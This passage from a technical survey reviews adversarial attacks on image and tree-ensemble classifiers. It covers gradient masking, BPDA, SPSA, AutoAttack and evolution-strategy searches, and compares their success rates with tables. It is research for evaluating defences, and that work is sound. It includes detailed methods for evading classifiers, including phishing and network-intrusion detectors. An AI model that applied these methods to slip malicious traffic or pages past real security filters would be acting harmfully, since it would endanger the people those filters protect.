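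Athalye and colleagues attacked random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Ten draws per step were enough against the network that switches off neurons. Averaging reduced the accuracy of the random resizing defence to zero. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had called an attack over more random choices computationally impossible.

Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly. It replaces each image with a close match from a network that generates digits. They first searched for adversarial examples among the digits this network can generate, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. This attack always fooled the idealised defence but failed against the real one, whose matching is imperfect. They then used BPDA, which fooled the real defence on 45% of the images.

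Repaired gradients defeated six of the seven defences, and examples made with the ordinary gradients of the unprotected network defeated the seventh, a detector. None of these successful attacks used gradient-free search, but black-box evidence still helped with diagnosis. Adversarial examples made on a different network had cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been failing.

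BPDA's success against thermometer encoding suggests that jumps alone don't protect a model. An attacker could try the same approach on a tree ensemble by replacing each split with a ramp, but would need white-box access to know the thresholds where the ramps belong.

### SPSA and the two defences it broke

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested several of the same defences in the same year. Where they could not use a gradient, they estimated one with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from 1992. Each round has five steps:

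1. Draw many random directions v, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each direction, query the model at x + δv and x − δv, and divide the difference in margin by 2δ.
3. Multiply the result by v to get a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates and move the image in the direction that lowers the margin.
5. If the image is now outside the allowed limit, move it back to the nearest allowed point.

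Suppose the margin is 3 − 2a + b for two pixels a and b. The direction (1, 1) gives a slope of −1 and the estimate (−1, −1). The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of −3 and the estimate (−3, 3). Each estimate is wrong, but their average is (−2, 1), the true gradient. With thousands of pixels, averaging over random directions only approximates the gradient, and the error shrinks as the number of directions grows.

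Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per round and up to 100 rounds. At two queries per direction, an attack could take about 1.6 million queries per image, though many finished in fewer than ten rounds. The table compares the accuracy they measured for each defence under an attack like the one in its original paper with its accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The perturbation limits were 2 grey levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10.

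| Defence | Images | Original kind of attack | Strongest attack | Method of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | true gradient |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | averaged gradient |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% | true gradient |

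SPSA broke two defences, and gradient-based attacks broke two others. The denoising network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks that did not know which defence they faced. It was differentiable, but in their "white-box" test its inventors had only transferred adversarial examples from the undefended network. Uesato and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by following the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together.

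Both teams attacked PixelDefend and reduced its accuracy to almost the same level, 9% with BPDA and 10% with SPSA. These results are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different versions of the defence and Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images. SPSA doesn't require a suitable substitute function, as BPDA does, but it needs far more computation.

The adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This is useful evidence that misleading gradients were not causing PGD to miss many adversarial examples.

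### Does the choice of search matter?

Uesato and colleagues compared three gradient-free optimisers, SPSA, NES and ZOO, on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, all three reduced accuracy to zero. On ImageNet, with 2,048 directions per round, SPSA and NES both reduced accuracy to 2%, while ZOO reduced it only to 43%. Even with 8,192 directions, ZOO left accuracy at 10%. Uesato and colleagues believed that the choice of optimiser was "relatively unimportant", but their results support this only for SPSA and NES, which are nearly the same method, and not for ZOO.

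The claim is even less likely to hold for tree ensembles. SPSA moves every feature by exactly δ, so none of its samples can cross a threshold farther away than that. In the toy forest from the first section, with δ = 0.01, every query from 0.50 lands on 0.49 or 0.51, where the margin is 1, so the estimated slope is always zero. NES with a spread of 0.01 draws steps of varying length, and 2.3% of its samples cross the first threshold at 0.52. On a smooth network, both methods would measure nearly the same slope. The choice of attack also mattered in the 2026 tests on security data, where Square Attack fooled XGBoost far more often than ZOO did.

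Adversarial training proved practical for boosted trees, which Andriushchenko and Hein trained on examples from their Cube attack. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had also thought that it would be impractical for non-differentiable models, because gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks.

### Square Attack as part of AutoAttack

By 2020, the usual test of a new defence was PGD, often with a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search from the previous section, with 5,000 queries. AutoAttack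 succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks does. Croce and Hein included Square Attack because some classifiers completely defeat one kind of attack but not another.

The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they maximize. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss. If a network assigns a probability very close to 1 to the correct class, the gradient of this loss is so small that it rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. Dividing all the network's scores by 1,000 would not change any predictions, but it could restore the gradient. The other version therefore uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same when all the scores are rescaled.

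Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Square Attack alone produced a lower robust accuracy than each of the three gradient attacks on nine of them: eight MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. They did not report the combined result of the three gradient attacks, so the exact contribution of Square Attack is unknown. The table shows the robust accuracy of five of the networks.

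| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaled loss | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, near-certain predictions | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, alternative training loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| MNIST, standard adversarial training | 90.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

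On the eight MNIST networks, Square Attack's advantage over the best gradient attack ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. Gradient attacks with five restarts did not close the gap on any of them. Croce and Hein do not explain why. A network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 on nearly black-and-white digits may learn to compare pixels with a threshold near 0.5, which would make its output almost flat around most inputs.

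The ninth network is the most relevant to tree ensembles because its output jumps. In each layer, k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch a value on or off. The defence's originally reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB fooled the network on none of the images it had classified correctly, while the better version of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 32.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images with ten restarts and twice as many queries.

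On six other CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack beat the cross-entropy attack but lost to the one with the rescaled loss. The clearest example is the network with the alternative training loss. Square Attack showed that the network's apparent accuracy of 89.5% was far too high, but it took a gradient attack with a better loss to reduce it to zero. Square Attack was also the weakest attack on every randomised defence where Croce and Hein ran it.

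### A random forest on top of a network

The defences in the audit mostly tried to hide a gradient, but *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that removes it. They trained an ordinary image network, discarded its last layers, and trained a random forest on the output of the remaining layers. The combination was almost as accurate as the original network. It scored 82.7% instead of 83.4% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and 90.6% instead of 93.5% for the larger VGG-16.

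They claimed that the hybrid could "successfully and completely defend the white-box attacks". The white-box attack they used needs a gradient, so its 0% success rate was inevitable. They also tested the hybrid on adversarial examples made on the original network, and then tried three black-box attacks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the original network and the second is for the hybrid.

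| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the original network, success | 100% / 4.8% | 100% / 9.7% | 100% / 4.4% |
| ZOO, success | 89.7% / 5.4% | 86.8% / 3.6% | 98.9% / 0.9% |
| Substitute network, success | 47.2% / 44.9% | 70.3% / 69.7% | 45.7% / 43.1% |
| Boundary Attack, distance | 4.58 / 5.87 | 5.66 / 5.74 | 16.6 / 11.1 |

The forest seems to help a lot in the first two rows but little in the other two. In the substitute attack, the attacker queries the model, trains a new network to imitate it, and uses the new network's gradient to make adversarial examples. The forest hardly affected this attack's success. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels, starts from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image. The forest made the final distance from the original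 slightly larger on VGG-16, somewhat larger on AlexNet, and a third smaller on MNIST, where the hybrid was apparently easier to fool.

ZOO would be expected to fail on any forest because its measuring step is so small. The transferred examples were also a weak test, because Ding and colleagues generated them with no safety margin. The examples only just crossed the original network's boundary, so a slightly different boundary would be enough to make them fail. Their success also depended on the layer where the forest began. When Ding and colleagues attached the forest near the end of VGG-16, up to 57% of the transferred examples succeeded.

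Ding and colleagues also counted a longer attack time as a sign of robustness. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack took 5,500 seconds instead of 0.86. But Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten times as long to find an equally small change.

Ding and colleagues omitted several important attacks and cut another short, stopping the Boundary Attack after 100 steps, although others have run it for 25,000. They tried no evolution strategy or score-based random search, though Loshchilov and colleagues had already used evolution strategies against a forest in 2017. They cited the 2018 audit but did not try BPDA, even though the discarded layers of the original network would be a natural smooth substitute for the forest. They also set aside Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack on tree ensembles, saying that it handled regression trees and theirs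 were classification trees. That attack would have needed adapting for a different reason, because the forest takes the network's features as input, not pixels. One could find the nearest misclassified box in feature space, then use the network's gradient to change the image until its features fall inside that box.

### When a gradient-free attack wins

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking:

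- A single gradient step works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign leads to a common diagnostic rule that a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one on a differentiable model. If it does, the gradient-based attack has missed adversarial examples. The rule does not apply to tree ensembles, because gradient-based attacks fail on all of them, whether or not they are robust.

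The rule can detect unintentional masking. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied networks trained to reveal little about any one training image. Such training limits each image's influence on the network and adds random noise. Some of these networks seemed robust because PGD's success rate stopped rising however many steps it took. The Boundary Attack, however, fooled three of them on 81% to 95% of images within an l2 distance of 1, but fooled an ordinary network of the same design on only 19%. Most of the private networks' gradients were exactly zero, and the rest were extremely large. PGD and the Boundary Attack measured distance in different norms, so their success rates are not directly comparable, and the comparison between networks under the same attack is stronger evidence.

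A badly configured attack can cause a false alarm. PGD may have the wrong loss or too small a step, and fixing that may be enough to put it ahead again. Too small a step can also trigger the first warning sign, as it did in Rajhans and Khawarey's tests.

The rule can also miss masking when both attacks fail. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the accuracy of five of them when each pixel could change by up to 8 grey levels.

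| Network | One gradient step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial training with single steps | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping during training | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

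Gomes judged that all of these networks except the first mask their gradients. Yet SPSA's largest advantage over PGD, two points, was a false alarm on the first network. The samples were apparently only 100 to 200 images, so a difference this small could easily be chance. On two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, SPSA and PGD agreed to within half a point, and both overestimated robust accuracy by about 30 points. On the network trained with single steps, the rule works only if the tester compares SPSA with a single gradient step, because PGD attacks that network without difficulty.

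SPSA's small budget explains part of this. Gomes used 256 samples for 15 rounds, a small fraction of what Uesato and colleagues had allowed. In Croce and Hein's tests of the same two published defences, Square Attack lowered accuracy about five points more than PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but PGD with the rescaled loss lowered it by another 22 to 29 points. A gradient-free search with enough queries may therefore show that something is wrong but still greatly understate the problem.

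A gradient-free attack also cannot diagnose gradient masking if it targets the wrong model. In *REGroup*, Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's final decision with a vote among classifiers built from several of its layers. They ran SPSA and two other gradient-free attacks, found that the vote still classified 36% to 71% of the images correctly on one network, and concluded that the defence did not mask gradients. But they counted only images on which the attack had already fooled the network's ordinary output. This suggests that the attacks never queried the vote, in which case the test measured only whether adversarial examples for the undefended network transferred to the defended one. The denoising network that Uesato and colleagues broke had kept 75% accuracy in a transfer test but had 0% under direct attack.

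Gomes proposes measuring the gradient itself, which takes less computation than running a strong black-box attack. One measure compares the direction of a single gradient step with the direction that PGD finally takes, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. It was 0.72 for a network adversarially trained with PGD at a limit of 8 grey levels, about 0.45 to 0.48 for the two published defences, and 0.07 for the network trained with single steps. But an undefended network scored 0.06, and PGD fooled it on every image. A low score shows that the gradient changes direction quickly, which does not always stop an attack that takes many steps.

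## Image classifiers: evolution strategies against other gradient-free searches

Researchers have compared evolution strategies with other gradient-free searches almost entirely on image-classifying neural networks, whose scores usually change smoothly with the input. No experiment in this section attacked a tree ensemble, and rankings that depend on smoothness may not hold for trees. However, the number of features and the query budget affect a search on any classifier. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below could change each colour value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels.

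### Natural evolution strategies as an attack

The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues looks for the centre of a bell curve whose samples have the lowest average margin. Each round has three steps:

1. Query about 50 random points around the current centre.
2. Estimate the slope of the average margin with the smoothing formula from the first section.
3. Move the centre downhill, and pull it back if it exceeds the limit on the change.

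The word "natural" refers to the natural gradient, which corrects an ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the sampling distribution. The correction matters when a strategy also adapts the spread and shape of that distribution, but the attack keeps both fixed. Roith and colleagues show that the correction then only multiplies the step by s², where s is the spread. The attack is therefore ordinary gradient descent on a smoothed margin.

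An evolution strategy's gradient estimates are very rough when the input has many features. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures the estimate's accuracy. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On a smooth network with n features and N random directions, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + n/N). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so 50 directions give a cosine of about 0.018. The attack still makes progress because the errors differ from round to round and partly cancel.

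### Why tiling helps

Tiling divides the image into squares and applies the same change to every pixel in a square. Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry proposed it in 2018 because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. With 50 tiles along each side and three colour channels, the search has 7,500 variables instead of 150,528. This raises the cosine for 50 directions from 0.018 to 0.08.

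However, a tiled change can follow only the part of the gradient that is constant within each tile. If the gradients of neighbouring pixels were unrelated, this part would have about 22% of the gradient's full length (the square root of 7,500/150,528), and losing the rest would cancel the gain in accuracy from tiling. Tiling therefore helps a gradient estimator only to the extent that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

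Image networks are also unusually sensitive to random tiles. In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) tried random search with 50 tiles per side on Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The search fooled the network on 38% of the images, with a median of five queries per success.

Tiles that are too coarse can keep the search from finding adversarial examples. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 8 grey levels and 20,000 queries, CMA-ES fooled the network on 30.4% of images with 10 tiles per side, and on 40.2% with 20 tiles per side or no tiling. PGD, the standard gradient attack, reached 36%, so it also missed some adversarial examples. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) also object in *EvoBA* that tiles leave an easily visible grid pattern.

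### The first comparisons, 2019 to 2021

Meunier and colleagues compared several searches on Inception-v3. They gave each search 10,000 queries per image to cause any error on 10,000 images, and 100,000 queries per image to make the network output a particular wrong class on 1,000 images. All but the parsimonious attack used 50 tiles per side.

| Search | Any wrong class: success | Median queries | Chosen wrong class: success | Median queries |
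|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 100% | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 191 | 94.0% | 3,797 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 63 | 83.2% | 6,049 |
| (1+1) strategy, normal steps | 92.8% | 66 | not reported | not reported |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 149 | not reported | not reported |
| Random search | 38.2% | 5 | not reported | not reported |
| Parsimonious attack | 98.4% | 222 | 100% | 5,116 |
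| Bandits | 95.1% | 249 | 92.5% | 18,053 |

Diagonal CMA-ES learns how much to vary each variable but not which variables to change together. The (1+1) strategy doubles its step size after each success and divides it by the fourth root of 2 after each failure. Four failures undo one success, so the step size stays steady when one mutation in five succeeds. Cauchy steps are occasionally very long, which helps when the best values lie at the limits of the allowed range. Differential evolution makes new candidates by adding the difference between two members of a population to a third. The parsimonious attack is a combinatorial search that moves every value to one end of its allowed range. Bandits estimates gradients using information from earlier steps.

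The medians can mislead because they cover only successful attacks. Random search has the lowest median in the table because it succeeded only on the easiest images.

Qiu and colleagues found a larger advantage for CMA-ES on three networks that classify photographs. They allowed 10,000 queries per attack and used 32 tiles per side, or 3,072 variables. Their median query counts, in brackets, include failed attacks as 10,000 queries.

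| Network | (1+1) strategy | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2% (3) | 94.9% (3) | 100% (3) |
| Inception-v3 | 69.5% (32) | 86.9% (71) | 98.9% (53) |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7% (17) | 89.8% (19) | 99.9% (21) |

The difference grew on harder tasks. With a limit of 0.01 on ResNet-50, CMA-ES succeeded on 83.5% of images, NES on 35.7% and the (1+1) strategy on 22.1%. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class at the usual limit, the rates were 77.1%, 4.2% and 6.2%, respectively.

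The low medians are probably due more to the random tiles than to the searches. Each attack drew its starting values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and clipped them at ±0.05, so about 96% of the tiles started at the limit. The comparison also put NES at a disadvantage by using one sample per gradient estimate instead of about 50. With one sample, the plain form of the averaging formula always steps toward that sample, only somewhat farther when the loss is high, so the search is close to a random walk.

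The settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. With the same limit on changes and the same query budget, the (1+1) strategy with normal steps fooled Inception-v3 on 69.5% of images in this study but on 92.8% in the 2019 one. A likely reason is that Meunier and colleagues used a smooth function to keep changes within the limit, which avoids the flat regions that clipping creates.

Population size can also change the ranking. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran four searches on MNIST until each one succeeded, then compared how much each had changed the images. With 25 candidates per round, CMA-ES had the smallest average l2 change, 1.46, while a genetic algorithm and a simpler evolution strategy from OpenAI both averaged 1.95. With 100 candidates, the average rose to 1.83 for CMA-ES and fell to 1.66 for the OpenAI strategy. Luo and colleagues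 do not report query counts, so the results do not show which search was most efficient.

Ilie and colleagues developed EvoBA, an evolution strategy that tries to fool a classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. In each round, it picks one pixel at random, tries several random colours for it and keeps the best. With 15 colours per round and a limit of 10,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on all 50 photographs tested, using a median of 728.5 queries and changing about 82 pixels on average. As a control without selection, they changed many pixels at random in CIFAR-10 images. This succeeded on 69.5% of images, compared with 100% for EvoBA, and altered about 5.5 times as many pixels.

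### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues compared NES with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which keeps a population of candidates and moves them toward a weighted average, the consensus point:

c = Σ xᵢ exp(−α f(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(−α f(xᵢ))

Here f is the quantity to minimise, such as the margin, and α controls how heavily the best candidates are weighted. For the toy forest's candidates 0.49, 0.53 and 0.57, setting α = 3 puts the consensus point at 0.564, close to the 0.562 that the plain evolution strategy reached by ranking. Each candidate then moves toward this point, with added random noise proportional to its distance from the point, so the search is wide while the candidates are far apart and narrows as they converge.

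The method becomes consensus hopping if every candidate jumps directly to the consensus point and the next round samples around it with a fixed spread. Roith and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many samples and a smooth function, consensus hopping and NES both approximate gradient descent with comparable errors. The proof does not apply to tree ensembles. The two methods also performed almost identically in the paper's experiments.

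CBO, which keeps its population spread out, often behaved differently from NES. On CIFAR-10, both always made the classifier output the chosen wrong class, but CBO needed 494 queries on average, compared with 840 for diagonal CMA-ES and 1,823 for NES. The next table gives success rates on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, or 100,000 for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class.

| Allowed change | NES | CBO | Another search |
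|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles, any wrong class | 98.4% | 98.5% | 99.2% (full CMA-ES) |
| Tiles, chosen wrong class | 98.3% | 96.5% | 100% (full CMA-ES) |
| One pixel | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.1% (differential evolution) |
| Smooth wave patterns | 68.7% | 19.6% | 86.9% (SimBA) |
| Squares | 70.4% | 79.1% | 99.7% (Square Attack) |

The CMA-ES and Square Attack figures come from earlier papers, so small differences from those figures mean little. SimBA, which adds one wave pattern at a time and keeps it if the score improves, also made larger changes than the other two searches could make.

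No search was best on every task, and the kind of change tried on the image often mattered more than the search algorithm. When Roith and colleagues made CBO vary one wave pattern at a time, its success rate rose from 19.6% to 59.1%. When they made it add random squares, as Square Attack does, the rate rose from 79.1% to 98.8%, though they also changed other settings.

The one-pixel attack is the most relevant to trees because its objective has steps. The search treats the pixel's position as continuous, but the image changes only when the position crosses into a neighbouring pixel. If NES kept its usual spread of 0.001, which is 0.22 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, about two thirds of its samples would have left the pixel where it was. CBO and differential evolution, which spread their candidates more widely, succeeded about three times as often as NES. This is the same mismatch between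 sampling spread and step width as in the toy forest.

### Does the problem have many local optima?

A search that accepts only small improvements can stop at a local optimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks on image networks have many local optima and therefore need global search. They tested this with a simple local method that raises randomly chosen pixel values until the network makes an error, then reduces each changed value as far as it can while the error remains. Repeated runs on the same image ended with different pixels changed and different objective values.

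Different end points are weak evidence of local optima, because they would also occur without any. Suppose a linear classifier makes an error whenever the changes a and b to two pixels add up to at least 1. One run might end at (0.7, 0.3) and another at (0.2, 0.8), and in both cases reducing either value alone would remove the error. But the smallest l2 change that causes the error is unique, (0.5, 0.5), and a search that moved both values together could reach it from either point. The different end points may therefore result from the one-at-a-time search, which also stopped early on Zhang and colleagues' boosted trees.

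Zarzecki and Arabas also compared seven population methods with default settings. Each method tried 500 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or at most 250,000 queries, and changed pixels individually without tiling. The targets were a CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-18, which classifies photographs. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of 77 and 20 images. The table gives success rates for attacks with a small penalty (weight 0.1) on the size of the change.

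| Method | CIFAR-10, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 0.2 | Photographs, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61.0% | 97.4% | 90% |
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% | 80% |
| JADE | 50.7% | 81.8% | 80% |
| SHADE | 40.3% | 89.6% | 80% |
| SADE | 37.7% | 66.2% | 80% |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 32.5% | 62.3% | 90% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 53.2% | 50% |

JADE, SHADE and SADE are versions of differential evolution that tune their own settings. The grey wolf optimiser moves candidates toward the three best, and INFO moves them toward weighted averages. The genetic algorithm did best overall, but with only 20 photographs, a difference of ten percentage points is two photographs.

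Without the penalty, every successful run on CIFAR-10 succeeded in its first round, when the 500 candidates were still random, so the later rounds added no successes for any of the seven methods. Adding the penalty raised differential evolution's success rate at a limit of 0.1 from 28.6% to 59.7%, although a penalty on large changes should not make errors easier to cause. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that the penalty pulls the population toward useful changes, but they do not explain why the later rounds failed without it, which leaves a question about the set-up.

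The comparison did not include CMA-ES or any other evolution strategy that learns a covariance. The 2019 tile attacks succeeded more often with a smaller perturbation limit and a fraction of the queries, although on a different network. A large population therefore does not seem to make up for searching 150,528 pixel values separately.

### CMA-ES as a starting point

CMA-ES can quickly find a change that fools a classifier but then fail to make that change small. In *EvoGrad*, Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2025) combined CMA-ES with a method that trains a small neural network to predict the gradient from sampled outputs. EvoGrad gives more weight to samples in regions that CMA-ES identifies as promising. They attacked image classifiers in spaces of more than 30,000 variables, trying to cause errors with as little distortion as possible.

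| Method | Classifier's accuracy | Mean squared change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 2% | 0.05 | 20 minutes |
| EvoGrad | 2% | 0.001 | 6 hours |
| CMA-ES, then EvoGrad | 2% | 0.001 | 3 hours |

Kfir and colleagues write that CMA-ES alone did not reach a satisfying adversarial example. The accuracy column shows that it fooled the classifiers, so the problem was the size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared change of 0.05 means a typical change of 0.22 per pixel, compared with 0.03 for EvoGrad. Starting from the CMA-ES result halved EvoGrad's running time. The comparison reports times instead of query counts, and CMA-ES stopped after 20 minutes, so it does not show how the methods would rank with the same number of queries.

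The same pattern appeared on COCO, a collection of mathematical test functions. CMA-ES led at first, but EvoGrad overtook it after about 8,000 evaluations. With the full budget, CMA-ES solved 61% of the problems and EvoGrad solved 92%. Adding a trust region, which limits the search area, raised CMA-ES to 74%, but its success rate still fell on problems with more than 40 dimensions.

### CMA-ES with only a label

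A hard-label attack cannot rank candidates by margin, so *EvolBA* ranks them by distance from the original image instead. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between that image and the original. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Sample 39 or more candidates around the current boundary point and query their labels.
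2. Average the directions that led to a wrong class, with more weight on candidates closer to the original, and subtract the directions that led to the correct class.
3. Move in the resulting direction, halving the step until the new point is misclassified.
4. Return to the boundary along the line toward the original, and try a shorter step if the distance has grown.

HopSkipJump follows a similar cycle, but EvolBA weights the candidates and uses diagonal CMA-ES to learn how much to vary each pixel value. It can also mix fine detail from a fractal image into the starting image, or into the current one during the search, to escape a poor region. Its advantage over earlier attacks was on images where those attacks had difficulty.

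In preliminary tests, the sampling spread affected the final l2 distance far more than the main covariance learning rate did. The distance was 60.5 with a spread of 1, 5.28 with 0.01 and 2.37 with 0.001, and it rose only slightly with still smaller spreads. With learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.4, the distance stayed between 2.19 and 2.48 and showed no steady trend. These results give little reason to think that the learned covariance was important.

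### When learning a covariance pays

CMA-ES often won these comparisons, probably because it uses a population, ranks it and adapts the step size, rather than because of its covariance matrix. With Hansen's recommended learning rates, Qiu and colleagues' runs would have replaced only about 0.06% of the matrix over all 400 rounds, and the average successful attack on ResNet-50 took 281 queries, or about 11 rounds. The cloud of samples must therefore have stayed almost round, as it did for MA-ES in the 2017 attack on a random forest.

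Meunier and colleagues attribute the success of full CMA-ES in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong class, to its greater precision. But at the same learning rates, an average successful run would have replaced less than 0.01% of the covariance matrix. The diagonal version learned much faster but succeeded less often, perhaps because it reduced the variation of some tiles too soon. A run with covariance learning switched off would test this, but Meunier and colleagues do not report one.

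At the recommended learning rates, new information makes up about 63% of a search's covariance matrix after roughly 2n² queries if the matrix is full, or roughly 6n if it is diagonal, where n is the number of variables.

| Variables | Example | Full covariance | Diagonal covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | NF-ToN-IoT network traffic | 260 | 65 |
| 48 | phishing pages | 4,600 | 280 |
| 83 | HIKARI-2021 network traffic | 13,000 | 480 |
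| 784 | MNIST digits | 1.2 million | 4,400 |
| 3,072 | photographs with 32 tiles per side | 18 million | 17,000 |
| 7,500 | photographs with 50 tiles per side | 105 million | 42,000 |

A search may learn one useful direction much sooner than a full matrix, and LM-MA-ES exploits this. But a tester with 10,000 queries has little reason to use a full matrix on images, where it also takes far more computation. A full matrix is realistic for a few dozen variables, and a diagonal one for up to about 1,500. Whether learning the matrix then improves the attack depends on the classifier.

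### What carries over to tree ensembles

The estimates in the table depend only on the number of variables and the algorithm's settings, so they also apply to trees. They suggest that CMA-ES may be better suited to tabular security data than to images. With 48 features, CMA-ES with a diagonal covariance could learn which features to vary more within a few hundred queries. With a full covariance, it could learn which features must cross their thresholds together within several thousand. The initial spread must still be wide enough for samples to cross thresholds.

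Tiling has no obvious counterpart in tabular data, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Cascioli and colleagues use the nearest equivalent, restricting the search to features that changed in earlier attacks. Random tiled noise helped many of the image attacks make quick early progress, but there is no evidence that trees have a similar weakness.

In a tree-based classifier, each flat section of the decision boundary is a threshold on a single feature. A hard-label attack that samples only near a point on one section can detect only that feature, however many candidates it tries. EvolBA's best spread of 0.001 may be far too small for such a boundary, because the candidates must reach several sections to reveal how features jointly affect the classification.

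A simple, direct test on trees would be to attack the phishing models with three versions of CMA-ES (fixed spherical, diagonal and full covariance), Square Attack and NES, giving each the same number of queries. CMA-ES and NES would each need to be run with several initial spreads.

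## Evolutionary attacks on records that must stay valid

Many of the records that tree ensembles classify must obey rules. For example, a loan's monthly payment depends on its size, interest rate and length, and a network packet cannot exceed a maximum size. Rajhans and Khawarey's attacks on security classifiers ignored such rules, so the attacks could produce records that no real attacker could send. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced MoEvA2, an evolutionary search for records that fool the classifier and obey the rules. In its first tests, MoEvA2 fooled two neural networks on at least 97% of records, while a standard gradient attack found no valid adversarial examples.

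### When a small change makes a record impossible

Unlike an image, which almost always stays valid after a small change, a record can become impossible. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of constraint. One makes some features immutable. For example, a borrower can misstate an income but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. Another sets upper or lower bounds. A third requires many features to be whole numbers or categories. Programs usually store a category as one column per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the rest, so a protocol that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP is close to TCP in any norm but has no meaning.

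The fourth kind of constraint links several features. For a loan of size L with monthly interest rate R and a term of T months, the monthly payment I has to be

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

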